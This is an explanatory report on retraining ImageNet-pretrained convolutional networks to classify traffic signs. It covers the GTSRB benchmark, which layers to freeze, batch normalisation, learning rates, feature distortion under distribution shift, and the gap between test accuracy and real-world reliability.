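# Retraining ImageNet-pretrained networks to classify traffic signs, and how reliable the results are

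## What is being reused, and for what task?

Traffic-sign recognition is the automatic reading of road signs from camera images. Carmakers introduced it in production cars around 2008, at first only for round speed-limit signs. Driver-assistance systems now recognise a much wider range of signs. The core software is usually a convolutional neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights using labelled examples.

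Many developers start with a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, rather than with random weights. They then train it further on pictures of signs. The first stage is called pretraining, and reusing its weights for a different task is called transfer learning. The resulting classifier often scores around 99% on the standard German test.

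### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers and ends with one score per class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the usual layer, which has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights at every position by the pixel values underneath, and adds the products. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern, so the sums form a map of where that pattern occurs. A rectifier then sets negative values to zero. Many layers also include pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to the pixels.

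The network that Zeiler and Fergus trained has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in its first layer. After five such layers, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has become 9,216 numbers, which further layers combine. Numbers that describe an image in this way are its features, and the layers that compute them are the backbone. The classification head, the final layer or layers, turns the features into one raw score z for each class. A function known as softmax converts the raw scores into positive values that add up to 1:

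p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)]

Here C is the number of classes, and the class with the largest p is the network's answer.

Training needs a measure of error, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This error is close to zero when p is nearly 1 and grows without limit as p falls toward zero. Backpropagation calculates how the error would change with each weight, and the training procedure then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network this way on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, going through the set 70 times, which took around 12 days on one graphics card of the time.

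To find out what the trained filters responded to, they traced the strongest activations in each layer back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and the third to textures such as mesh patterns and text. The fourth responded to parts typical of particular classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. They then retrained only the softmax classifier on top and beat the best published results on two other photograph collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. Filters for corners, coloured edges and the texture of lettering are plainly useful for reading a road sign, but filters for dogs' faces are not, so anyone who retrains a network has to decide how much of it to keep.

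### ImageNet, and why sign classifiers borrow from it

ImageNet began as an attempt to illustrate most English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how its makers sent the names of objects to image search engines in several languages and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. By August 2014 the full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most people use "ImageNet" to mean the subset for an annual competition, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. The team checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found only five errors.

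ImageNet's classes have little to do with roads. They include 120 breeds of dog but only one class for street signs. Training on ImageNet therefore doesn't teach a network to distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80, and a developer who reuses the network's weights gets general-purpose filters but no knowledge of what signs mean.

The argument for reusing ImageNet features is that some of them are general enough to serve a new task. Networks trained on natural images nearly all learn striped edge detectors and blobs of colour in their first layer, whatever the dataset, while the last layer is specific to the classes in hand. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) measures how features change from general to specific between these layers. Reusing the general features helps most when the new dataset is much smaller than the old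 one, because a large network trained from scratch on few images tends to overfit, meaning it fits the peculiarities of its training images and does worse on others. Classifying traffic signs is fairly distant from the original ImageNet task. Yosinski and colleagues found that features transfer less well the further apart the two tasks are, though even features from a distant task can be better than random ones.

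Labelled signs are scarce because the ImageNet method of typing a name into a search engine does not work for them. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild*, point out that few people upload street photographs with signs in them, and that those who do will not have tagged the pictures with the signs' names. The team instead annotated Chinese street-view panoramas by hand. Only 10,000 of the 100,000 images contained signs, about 30,000 signs in all, and only 45 classes had the 100 examples the team required for training. Labelling is slow even for a company with street images from all over the world. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) has outlines for 257,543 signs but class labels for only 82,724 of them.

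### Finding a sign and naming it

A traffic sign may fill only a small part of an image from a car's camera. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a sign 80 pixels across in an image 2,000 pixels across, about 0.2% of the area. Software has to find the sign first (detection) and then decide which sign it is (classification). The retrained networks in this report do only classification. They receive a crop that already contains a sign and choose from a fixed list of classes.

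This division explains why ImageNet networks fit the task easily. Both tasks amount to naming the main object in an image. In the ImageNet photographs where objects have been outlined, the object takes up 35.8% of the picture on average, and in a cropped sign image the sign takes up most of it.

A classification score does not count signs that the detector misses, because they never reach the classifier. The detector may also mistake an advertisement or a lorry's rear panel for a sign, and a classifier with only sign classes will then label that crop as a sign. In 2016, Zhu and colleagues criticised the standard German test because its crops include no such false alarms. They argued that near-perfect scores had made the problem look solved, although the data were not representative of real tasks.

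### The German benchmark

That test is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report in *Man vs. Computer* that they recorded about 10 hours of video while driving on various types of German road, always in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. From this video they labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes.

The team then reduced the number of images. A car that passes a sign slowly produces up to 250 nearly identical frames of it, while a fast pass may produce five. The team discarded every track (the series of images of one physical sign) with fewer than 30 images, then every class with fewer than nine tracks, and took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes, from just over 1,700 physical signs. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which hosts the data,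 confirms that each physical sign occurs only once. The crops range from 15 to more than 200 pixels wide and include a narrow border around the sign.

These rules were sensible for a competition, but they removed some of the difficult cases. At 25 frames per second, the minimum of 30 images excluded most signs visible for less than about 1.2 seconds. The minimum of nine tracks, applied next, helped cut the number of classes from 70 to 43. The team also recorded nothing at night.

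The published training set has 39,209 images (*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2025), and the test set has 12,630. All images of one physical sign fall on the same side of that split. The training images show only about 1,300 different signs, an average of about 30 per class. Classes vary widely in size, and speed limits make up a third of the data. This is little variety for a network with millions of weights, which is the usual reason for starting from ImageNet.

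Other countries have comparable collections. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 of them alongside TS-1M, their own worldwide compilation. A selection from their list shows how GTSRB compares.

| Dataset | Country | Classes | Labelled signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,840 |
| BelgiumTS | Belgium | 62 | 7,125 |
| CTSRD | China | 58 | 5,998 |
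| TT100K | China | 127 | 30,000 |
| RTSD | Russia | 106 | 105,509 |
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,855 |
| ARTS | United States | 175 | 36,187 |

GTSRB has the fewest classes in this selection and the most images per class, at about 1,200. The Belgian set has about 115 per class. The American LISA set is smaller and rougher. Its pictures come from different cameras, some are in greyscale, and the smallest signs measure 6 by 6 pixels, according to UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page. A GTSRB score therefore measures performance with relatively many images per class and few classes to choose from. German roads have many more types of sign than GTSRB's 43. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of computer-rendered German signs with 211 classes, some of them for signs introduced in 2020, ten years after the drives that produced GTSRB's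 images.

### The 2011 competition

Stallkamp and colleagues built GTSRB for a public contest. More than 20 teams entered the online round, and the final took place at a neural-network conference in 2011. A committee of convolutional networks from IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won, classifying 99.46% of the test images correctly.

Its networks were small by later standards. Each took a crop scaled to 48 by 48 pixels and passed it through three convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and then two fully connected layers, the last with 43 outputs. The layer sizes imply about 1.5 million weights. The team trained on the original crops plus four contrast-adjusted copies of each, and randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the images on every pass. One network took about two hours to train and the whole committee took about 50, which suggests it had around 25 networks. All of them were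 trained only on sign images, not on ImageNet.

The organisers also tested people, dividing the test set among 32 volunteers in portions of 400 images. The volunteers averaged 98.84%. Because some portions might have been harder than others, the organisers then gave eight people the same 500 images and had the best of them classify the entire test set over several sessions. That person scored 99.22%. The committee made about 68 mistakes, the best individual about 99, and the 32 volunteers together nearly 150. The gap between the committee and the best individual is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but that individual beat every other algorithm in the final, including a second convolutional network at 98.31%. The test also suited the algorithms better than the people, because the volunteers saw only small, often blurred crops with no road around them. Stallkamp and colleagues acknowledge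 that the set-up did not reflect real traffic.

Small networks with no pretraining scored above 99% on this test in 2011, so a 99% score today is not enough to conclude that a retrained ImageNet network benefited from its pretraining.

The mistakes were not spread evenly. Stallkamp and colleagues sorted the 43 classes into six groups and reported the percentage correct in each.

| Sign group | Committee | Best individual | Average of volunteers |
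|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 |
| End of a restriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 |
| Mandatory (blue) | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 |
| Danger (triangular) | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 |
| Unique designs | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Speed limit signs were the hardest group for people and accounted for more than 70% of their errors, mostly because single digits are hard to make out at low resolution. The committee did better than people on these signs and was weakest on danger signs. Most of the methods tended to confuse signs within the same group, getting the general shape right but the number or pictogram wrong. Typical human errors on the triangular signs were mistaking the exclamation mark of the general warning for a traffic light, or a winding road for a leaping deer. These errors matter because the digits and pictograms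 tell drivers what the sign means.

The committee scored lower on unique designs because of a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, which produced more than 15% of all its errors. The committee misread half of the images in that sign's track, the ones so over-exposed that most of the yellow centre had vanished. People rarely have trouble with this class, because no other sign has its shape. A car relying on the committee could have misread that sign in the same light, despite the committee's average of 99.46%.

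### Accuracy, reliability and standalone use

Accuracy is the fraction of test images that a classifier labels correctly. GTSRB counts all mistakes equally, whichever two signs the classifier confuses. Reliability is how consistently a classifier gives correct answers, or signals uncertainty, across the conditions it will meet in use. Accuracy on one test set measures reliability only for the conditions in that set, in the proportions in which they occur there.

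The difference matters most for a standalone classifier, meaning a single model whose output a vehicle acts on without a second model, a map or a person to check it. If the classifier reports 80 in a 30 zone, the vehicle acts on an error that a comparison with a map might have revealed.

Sielemann and colleagues showed that a network with high test accuracy can be much less reliable on other images of the same sign classes. They trained ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, on GTSRB, and it scored 99.9% on GTSRB's own test images. They also rendered images of signs, including the 43 GTSRB classes, with simulated dirt, wear, shadow, blur and night scenes. On the rendered images of those 43 classes, the network scored 89.4% with one rendering program and 87.4% with another. Its error rate was about a hundred times higher than on the GTSRB test images, although the country and sign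 classes were the same.

Some of the loss may come from rendering artefacts that no real road would produce. But the rendered images are legible and similar enough to real signs that a network trained only on them correctly classified 98.3% of the real GTSRB photographs. Sielemann and colleagues also tested the GTSRB-trained network on CATERED, an older synthetic set, where it reached 77.1% accuracy. That figure deserves less weight, since even a network trained on CATERED reached only 86.1% there.

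## How is a pretrained network retrained, and which layers should be frozen?

Retraining starts with a network already trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The developer converts the sign images to the format used in pretraining, replaces the classification head, chooses which other layers to freeze, and trains the network on labelled signs. The choice of layers can greatly affect accuracy. On GTSRB, small ImageNet networks of the same type have scored about 68% when researchers trained only the new head and more than 99% when they trained every layer.

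### Preparing the images

Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, but GTSRB crops are often much smaller, so software enlarges each crop by estimating the new pixels from their neighbours. Enlarging a 30 by 30 crop takes it from 900 pixels to 50,176 but adds no detail, so an illegible digit stays illegible. The enlargement is useful because the network shrinks its feature maps from layer to layer. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces width and height 32-fold before its classification head, which would shrink a 30-pixel crop to a single position.

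The input can be smaller than 224 pixels wide. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) introduced the Visual Decathlon, a benchmark of ten image collections that includes GTSRB. They resized every image, including those from ImageNet, to 72 pixels on the shorter side, and their network took inputs of 64 by 64. After retraining, it still classified 97.53% of the signs correctly.

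The next step is to normalise the colours. For each of the three colour channels, the software computes

x' = (x − m) / d

where m and d are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the ImageNet training images. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A dark red value of 0.2 becomes (0.2 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about −1.24. Some pretrained networks use a different convention. The ResNet-50 in *Inference of Recyclable Objects with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), for example, took images from which the researchers had only subtracted the ImageNet mean. Whatever the convention was in pretraining, the developer should keep it, both in retraining and later in the car. A mismatch alters the brightness or contrast of every input. Full fine-tuning can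 correct for that during training, but a frozen backbone cannot.

Developers usually also vary the training images at random, which is called augmentation. Standard ImageNet training mirrors half of the pictures left to right, which is harmless for a picture of a dog but turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign. If the software flips half of the images in both classes and keeps their labels, each class ends up with the same mixture of left and right arrows, and a classifier trained on them can do no better than guess between the two. GTSRB has several such pairs, including keep left and keep right. Flipping top to bottom gives a give-way sign the outline of a danger sign.

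*Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) lists horizontal and vertical flips among the training settings for a sign detector. Mirroring may have done little harm there because the detector had only four classes, but it would be a mistake to use the same settings for a classifier that must distinguish left turns from right turns. In *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues included both turns among their 12 classes and used only random shifts, zooms and contrast changes. Developers who want mirrored images can limit mirroring to symmetrical signs, or swap the left and right labels whenever the software flips an arrow.

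### Replacing the head

ResNet-50 consists of a convolutional layer followed by 16 residual blocks in four stages. A residual block computes a correction to its input and adds the two together:

output = input + F(input)

where F stands for the block's own convolutional layers. The last block produces 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions. The network averages each map to a single number, which gives 2,048 features, and the original head turns these into 1,000 class scores.

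The developer discards that head and attaches one with an output for each sign class. If h_1 to h_2048 are the features, the new head computes the score of class k as

z_k = w_k1 h_1 + w_k2 h_2 + … + w_k2048 h_2048 + b_k

For GTSRB's 43 classes, the new head needs 2,048 × 43 + 43 = 88,107 weights, compared with 2,049,000 in the ImageNet head. The backbone has about 23.5 million, so the new head makes up less than 0.4% of the network. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the head for their worldwide collection, giving each pretrained network a linear head with random initial weights and 454 outputs.

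Some developers add a hidden layer to the head. The recycling classifier's head mapped 2,048 features to 256 intermediate values and then to three classes. With 43 classes, such a head would have 535,595 weights, about six times as many as the linear one. It can also combine features in ways a weighted sum cannot, so its accuracy is not comparable with that of a linear probe, which trains only a linear head on a frozen backbone.

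### Choosing which layers to train

Apart from the linear probe, the main options are partial freezing, which trains the head and some of the backbone's layers, and full fine-tuning, which trains the head and the whole backbone. The number of trained weights differs greatly between the options, as the following calculation for ResNet-50 with 43 classes shows.

| Option | What changes in training | Weights trained | Share of network |
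|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | New head | 88,107 | 0.4% |
| Partial freezing | New head and fourth stage | About 15.1 million | 64% |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | About 23.6 million | 100% |

The last of the backbone's four stages has more weights than the rest of the backbone combined, so a developer who freezes the first three to prevent overfitting is still training 15 million weights.

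A linear probe takes much less computation than either alternative. Since the backbone never changes, the software can compute each image's features once, store them, and fit the head to the stored features. The other two options require a pass through the whole network for every image in every round of training.

The usual advice, which Yosinski and colleagues set out in 2014, is to freeze the copied layers when they have many weights and the new dataset is small, and to fine-tune them when the dataset is large. It is hard to say whether GTSRB counts as small or large, because it has many images per class but those images show few different physical signs.

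Developers often choose which layers to freeze by trial and error. *Pre-trained Under Noise* (2025), a study of bone fractures in medical images, froze each network and then unfroze parts of it until accuracy passed 95%. ResNet-50 needed its third and fourth groups of layers unfrozen, EfficientNet needed its last three layers, and VGG-16 needed only its classification layers. The right depth therefore depends on the network as well as on the images. Picking the depth that does best on the test images inflates the test score, so this kind of search needs separate validation images.

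### Batch normalisation in a frozen network

Freezing is less simple than it sounds in networks with batch normalisation, which include the whole ResNet family. A batch-normalisation layer usually follows a convolutional layer and rescales each of its output maps, or channels:

y = s × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the channel, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scale s and shift b are ordinary weights, but the layer calculates the mean and variance from the current batch of images during training. It also keeps running averages of both, which it uses later when the network classifies a single image.

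In common software, freezing a layer's weights fixes s and b but not the running averages. Unless the developer also switches the batch-normalisation layers to evaluation mode, the averages drift from values typical of ImageNet photographs toward values typical of signs, so the backbone is not really frozen. The head also trains on features that depend on which images share a batch, but in use it receives features computed from the running averages. Two studies that both report a "frozen" ResNet may differ in whether they fixed these averages.

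Keeping the ImageNet averages also has a drawback, because small, dark or washed-out crops can produce channels with a different mean and spread, which leaves the normalised values off-centre. Retraining s and b can correct this. Normalisation is one multiplication and one addition per channel, so a suitable s and b will offset any difference in μ and σ². In the network that Rebuffi and colleagues used, s and b make up less than 0.1% of the weights.

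### The loss and the learning rate

Retraining lowers the same error as pretraining, −log p for the correct class, which is known as the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the raw scores, the loss for an image of class c is

loss = log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_43)] − z_c

Training averages the loss over each batch. A new head with small random weights gives every class a probability of about 1/43, so the loss starts near log 43, or 3.76.

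The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. Suppose the image shows a 30 sign and the network gives probability 0.3 to "30" and 0.6 to "80". The derivatives are −0.7 and +0.6, so the next step raises the score for "30" and lowers the score for "80" by similar amounts.

Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives by the head's weights to compute how the backbone should change. Those weights are random at the start of training, so the first changes to the backbone depend largely on random numbers and can damage useful filters before the head has learned to classify signs well.

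One precaution is to train the backbone more slowly than the head by giving it a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates this with a small pretrained network and only 30 images of the new task. Full fine-tuning, with a learning rate about 30 times smaller for the backbone than for the head, reached 76.7% on average over eight runs, compared with 69.5% for a frozen backbone. The advice with so few images would usually be to freeze the backbone, so a low learning rate seems to offer some of the same protection as freezing while still letting the features adapt.

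Another precaution is to train in two stages. *Deep Learning for Pavement Condition Evaluation Using Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes the common version, in which the developer freezes the pretrained layers while training the new head, then unfreezes them and continues training at a very low learning rate.

There is no standard learning rate for traffic signs. Zhao and colleagues trained their ResNets with stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, starting at a rate of 0.1 and reducing it at the 10th, 20th and 30th pass through the data. For EdgeNeXt, a more recent design, they used the AdamW optimiser and raised the rate to 0.006 over three passes, then gradually lowered it to 0.000001. The ResNet and EdgeNeXt rates are not directly comparable, because AdamW rescales the step for each weight. *Visual Feature Encoding for GNNs on Road Networks* (2022) tried rates of 0.0001,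 0.001 and 0.01 on a 45-class collection of aerial images and kept whichever did best on validation images. This approach is sensible for signs too.

Such details can matter as much as the choice of network. Rebuffi and colleagues reported 97.53% accuracy on GTSRB with full fine-tuning. *SpotTune* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) lists a later result of 99.42% from Rebuffi's group, also with full fine-tuning, for a small residual network on the Decathlon version of GTSRB. The error rate fell by more than three quarters, from 2.47% to 0.58%.

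### Why early layers transfer better than late ones

The case for freezing early layers goes back to experiments in 2013 and 2014. Zeiler and Fergus used images to show that filters become more specialised from layer to layer. Yosinski and colleagues then measured how much accuracy a network loses when it reuses each layer.

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. For every n from 1 to 7, it then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top and trained only the new layers on B. If the resulting network is as accurate as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers must be as useful for B as layers trained on B.

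As a control, the team also copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the layers above them on B. This tested whether freezing does harm even when the features are ideal.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped slightly when layer 3 was also copied, and more clearly from layer 4 on. Surprisingly, the control also got worse, mostly when layer 4 or 5 was the last one frozen, even though its frozen features came from the same task. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had developed features that depended on each other, and that new layers trained on top of frozen ones could not recover this combination. This caused most of the loss when three to five layers were copied, but with six or seven, the main cause was that the features had become too specific to A.

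So a cut in the middle of a network can reduce accuracy even when the features below it suit the new task perfectly. Both losses disappeared when the team let the copied layers train as well. Those networks were even more accurate than the ones trained only on B, by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 2.1 points when at least five layers had been copied. Extra training time did not explain the gain, since the control networks trained for just as long without the same improvement.

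These results may not fully apply to current sign classifiers. Two random halves of ImageNet are far more similar to each other than ImageNet is to traffic signs, and each half had more than 16 times as many images as the GTSRB training set. The network also had no residual connections, and Guo and colleagues doubt that the conclusions hold for residual networks, which behave more like a collection of shallow networks than a single chain of layers.

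Newer work on how networks train fits the general picture. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* compares each layer's output during training with the output of the finished network. It does this for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The early layers came close to their final state quickly, while the deep layers kept changing for much longer. This suggests that early filters are easy to learn, but the experiment did not directly test transfer or use traffic signs.

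Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence on signs. They froze the first four of the 12 residual blocks in their Decathlon network, and it still reached 99.52% on GTSRB. At least in that network, the early filters learned from ImageNet were good enough for German signs without retraining.

### What a frozen backbone costs on traffic signs

Freezing the whole backbone is a different case. Guo and colleagues collected Visual Decathlon results on GTSRB for small residual networks pretrained on ImageNet.

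| What the researchers trained | Accuracy on GTSRB (%) |
|---|---|
| New head only | 68.18 |
| New head, batch-normalisation scales and shifts | 95.82 |
| New head and small added layers, in series | 99.27 |
| New head and small added layers, in parallel | 99.38 |
| Every layer | 99.42 |
| New head and three selected blocks | 99.48 |

The fully frozen backbone reached 68.18% accuracy, which would mean about 4,000 mistakes on GTSRB's 12,630 test images, compared with about 73 for full fine-tuning. The differences among the last three rows are too small to rank the methods, since a gap of 0.1 points is about 13 images.

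Changing only the scales and shifts (second row), while leaving all the filters unchanged, removed most of the errors. Many of the ImageNet filters must therefore respond to details that distinguish signs, but the frozen network combines their outputs in proportions that suit photographs of animals and household objects. The result was still slightly below the 96.55% that a network trained from scratch reached in the same benchmark.

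Larger and newer ImageNet-pretrained networks still score far below the human average on the GTSRB test images when their layers are frozen. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to compare CLIP, their network trained on images and captions, with dozens of older networks. They removed each network's classification layer, computed features for 26,640 GTSRB training images, and fitted a linear classifier to those features. They used validation images to set the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. ResNet-101, which was pretrained on ImageNet and is twice as deep as ResNet-50, reached 72.5% on the test images. Most of the nine ImageNet-trained EfficientNets, a newer family, scored between 75.8% and 80.8%.

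The final features of an ImageNet-pretrained network may be particularly poor for recognising digits. On a Decathlon collection of house-number digits, the frozen network scored 43.54% and the fully fine-tuned one 96.55%. This weakness would lower accuracy most on GTSRB's many speed limit signs. The averaging step before the head could also make the frozen network less accurate on signs, because it discards where in the image each feature occurred. Losing those positions matters little for recognising a dog, but may make it harder to distinguish signs with the same parts in a different arrangement.

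Gimaletdinova and colleagues found an even larger gap on a different set of signs. They used 12 of the 26 types of sign that volunteers had photographed, some partly hidden by trees or other objects, and added images from a public collection. With only a new output layer trained, EfficientNetB0 reached 50.63% and a ResNet 51.9%. With all layers unfrozen, VGG-16 reached 99%, and EfficientNetB0 was among the three best networks. The paper gives no exact figure for the unfrozen EfficientNetB0, so the improvement within a single network is unknown. Scores near 51% are surprisingly low for 12 classes, given what Radford and colleagues got from similar networks with 43. Partly hidden signs, too little training of the output layer or a mistake in normalisation could each partly explain this. The team's own small network reached 96% with no pretraining, so the frozen ImageNet backbones were clearly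 the wrong choice here.

For accuracy on ordinary test images, then, the evidence on signs favours letting the backbone adapt. It does not have to adapt everywhere.

### Can full fine-tuning damage useful features?

Full fine-tuning changes a network a great deal. When Rebuffi and colleagues fully fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on traffic signs, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from about 60% to 1.4%. Some of the drop may only mean that the new features no longer match the old ImageNet head. A sign classifier does not need to classify ImageNet photographs, but the lost features might also have helped it recognise signs in conditions that the training images do not show.

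*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on ten pairs of datasets that differ by a distribution shift, meaning that the test images differ in kind from the training images. Full fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on test images of the same kind as the training images, averaging 85% against 83% for linear probes, but less accurate on the shifted images, averaging 59% against 66%.

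Kumar and colleagues base their explanation on a simplified network with two linear layers, where a backbone B turns an input x into features Bx and a head v turns these into an answer. Each training step changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so B stays as pretraining left it in all other directions. The head adjusts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones. They call this feature distortion.

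For example, suppose the correct answer is 2x_1 + 2x_2, and pretraining has produced a perfect feature, h = x_1 + x_2, so the head only has to multiply it by 2. Suppose also that x_2 is zero in every training example. In sign recognition, x_2 might represent something that appears only at night, if all the training images were taken during the day.

A linear probe keeps h fixed and raises the head from 0 to 2, which makes the network correct for every input, including those with a non-zero x_2. Full fine-tuning changes both the head v and the coefficient a of x_1. If the steps are very small, a² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when a × v = 2, at a ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The network then fits the training data perfectly, but the coefficient of x_2 is still 1, so the network multiplies x_2 by 1.25 instead of 2. This error doesn't show up on test inputs where x_2 is zero.

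According to Kumar and colleagues, stopping fine-tuning early does not help, because the simplified network never does as well on shifted data as the linear probe. They instead train the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so the error is zero and nothing else changes. On the ten real pairs of datasets, this two-stage method was about 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on shifted ones. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less and took little extra computing time.

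Developers had used two-stage training before, but to improve fine-tuning in general, not to protect against shift. It is uncertain whether it gives that protection on traffic signs, since none of the ten pairs consists of traffic signs. The pretrained networks were also different. They were CLIP and MoCo-v2, which learns from images without labels, while most sign classifiers start from networks trained on ImageNet's labels.

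The argument also assumes that the pretrained features already suit the new task. When Kumar and colleagues switched to an older network with weaker features, full fine-tuning could do better than the linear probe even under distribution shift. In their main experiments, the linear probe was only 2 points behind full fine-tuning on familiar images. On GTSRB, the Decathlon network's linear probe was 31 points behind, so by this measure ImageNet's final features do not suit traffic signs well.

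That gap is too large for a linear probe to be a safeguard against distribution shift on traffic signs. Full fine-tuning would have to lose more than 30 points under shift before a probe that starts at 68% could match it, even if the probe lost nothing. The network that Sielemann and colleagues tested on rendered signs lost at most about 13 points.

Training the head first is more promising, though the benefit could be smaller than 10 points. After the first stage, a head on ImageNet features will still misread roughly a quarter to a third of the signs, and correcting those errors in the second stage will change the backbone considerably. The method still avoids sending random changes through the backbone at the start, and it takes little extra work to try. A direct test would be to retrain the same ImageNet network on GTSRB with and without the first stage and compare the results on signs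 photographed at night.

### Retraining only selected layers

The simplest option between freezing the backbone and fine-tuning the whole network is to retrain only the last few blocks. Guo and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50 on five image datasets, none of them traffic-sign datasets. Three of the datasets show the general trend (accuracy in %).

| What they trained | Birds | Cars | Paintings |
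|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 74.07 | 70.81 | 61.60 |
| Head and last block | 78.68 | 81.73 | 68.96 |
| Head and last two blocks | 80.34 | 85.36 | 70.82 |
| Head and last three blocks | 81.54 | 88.21 | 72.68 |
| Every layer | 81.86 | 89.74 | 75.60 |

Accuracy generally rose with each additional block retrained, and most of the gain came from the first one or two. For birds, retraining three of the 16 blocks was nearly as good as retraining all of them. For flowers and sketches, adding the third block lowered accuracy slightly, though full fine-tuning was still the best of these options.

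Retraining blocks elsewhere in the network can work better than retraining the last ones. Guo and colleagues' method, SpotTune, keeps a frozen and a trainable copy of each block, and a second, smaller network selects which copy to use for each image. A simpler variant retrains the same three blocks for all images, but they can be anywhere in the network. On cars, this variant reached 90.51%, compared with 88.21% for retraining the last three blocks. On GTSRB, it reached the 99.48% shown in the earlier table, with nine of the 12 blocks unchanged. The three blocks are selected during training, so a developer cannot use this result to choose them in advance.

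Rebuffi and colleagues also found that retraining only the last two convolutional layers gave a lower average score over the ten Decathlon collections (64.7%) than retraining only the batch-normalisation scales and shifts (71.76%), which involves far fewer weights. They attribute the lower score to overfitting.

Their own proposal was to add small trainable layers, called adapters, and leave the original filters frozen. Each adapter computes a correction from its input and adds it:

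output = x + α * x

Here α is a set of 1×1 filters, and * stands for convolution. If α is zero in every adapter, the network behaves as it did after pretraining. Training can therefore keep the features close to the ImageNet ones when there are few images and change them more when there are many. The adapters add about 11% to the network's weights, and this design achieved the 99.27% in the GTSRB table.

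Iakovleva, Alahari and Verbeek (2023), in *Multi-Domain Learning with Modulation Adapters*, keep each existing 3 by 3 filter but scale all nine of its weights by one trainable number, which needs a ninth as many trainable weights as retraining the filters. They also train separate batch-normalisation layers and a separate head for each collection. The average over the ten Decathlon collections was 78.7%, but it fell to 72.5% when they scaled only the central weight of each filter.

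Adapters mainly save storage when one backbone is used for several tasks, so they save little in a car that runs a single sign classifier. But a manufacturer that sells in many countries could keep one shared backbone and store a small set of adapters and a head for each country's signs.

All these comparisons measure accuracy on test images that resemble the training images. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied which layers to retrain when a network has to adapt to a different kind of image. Across seven tasks, retraining a well-chosen group of layers matched or beat the usual methods, and the best group depended on the type of shift. For corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, retraining only the first few layers worked best.

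This is the opposite of the usual advice to freeze the early layers. That advice applies when the classes change, as they do from ImageNet to signs, because the late layers then need the most adjustment. If only the image quality changes, the difference first appears in the early layers, and correcting it there lets the later layers work as before. A developer who already has a good daytime sign classifier and a small labelled set of foggy or blurred signs might therefore do better to retrain the classifier's first layers than its last. Lee and colleagues did not test this on traffic signs, and it would not help with a kind of bad weather for which the developer has no images.

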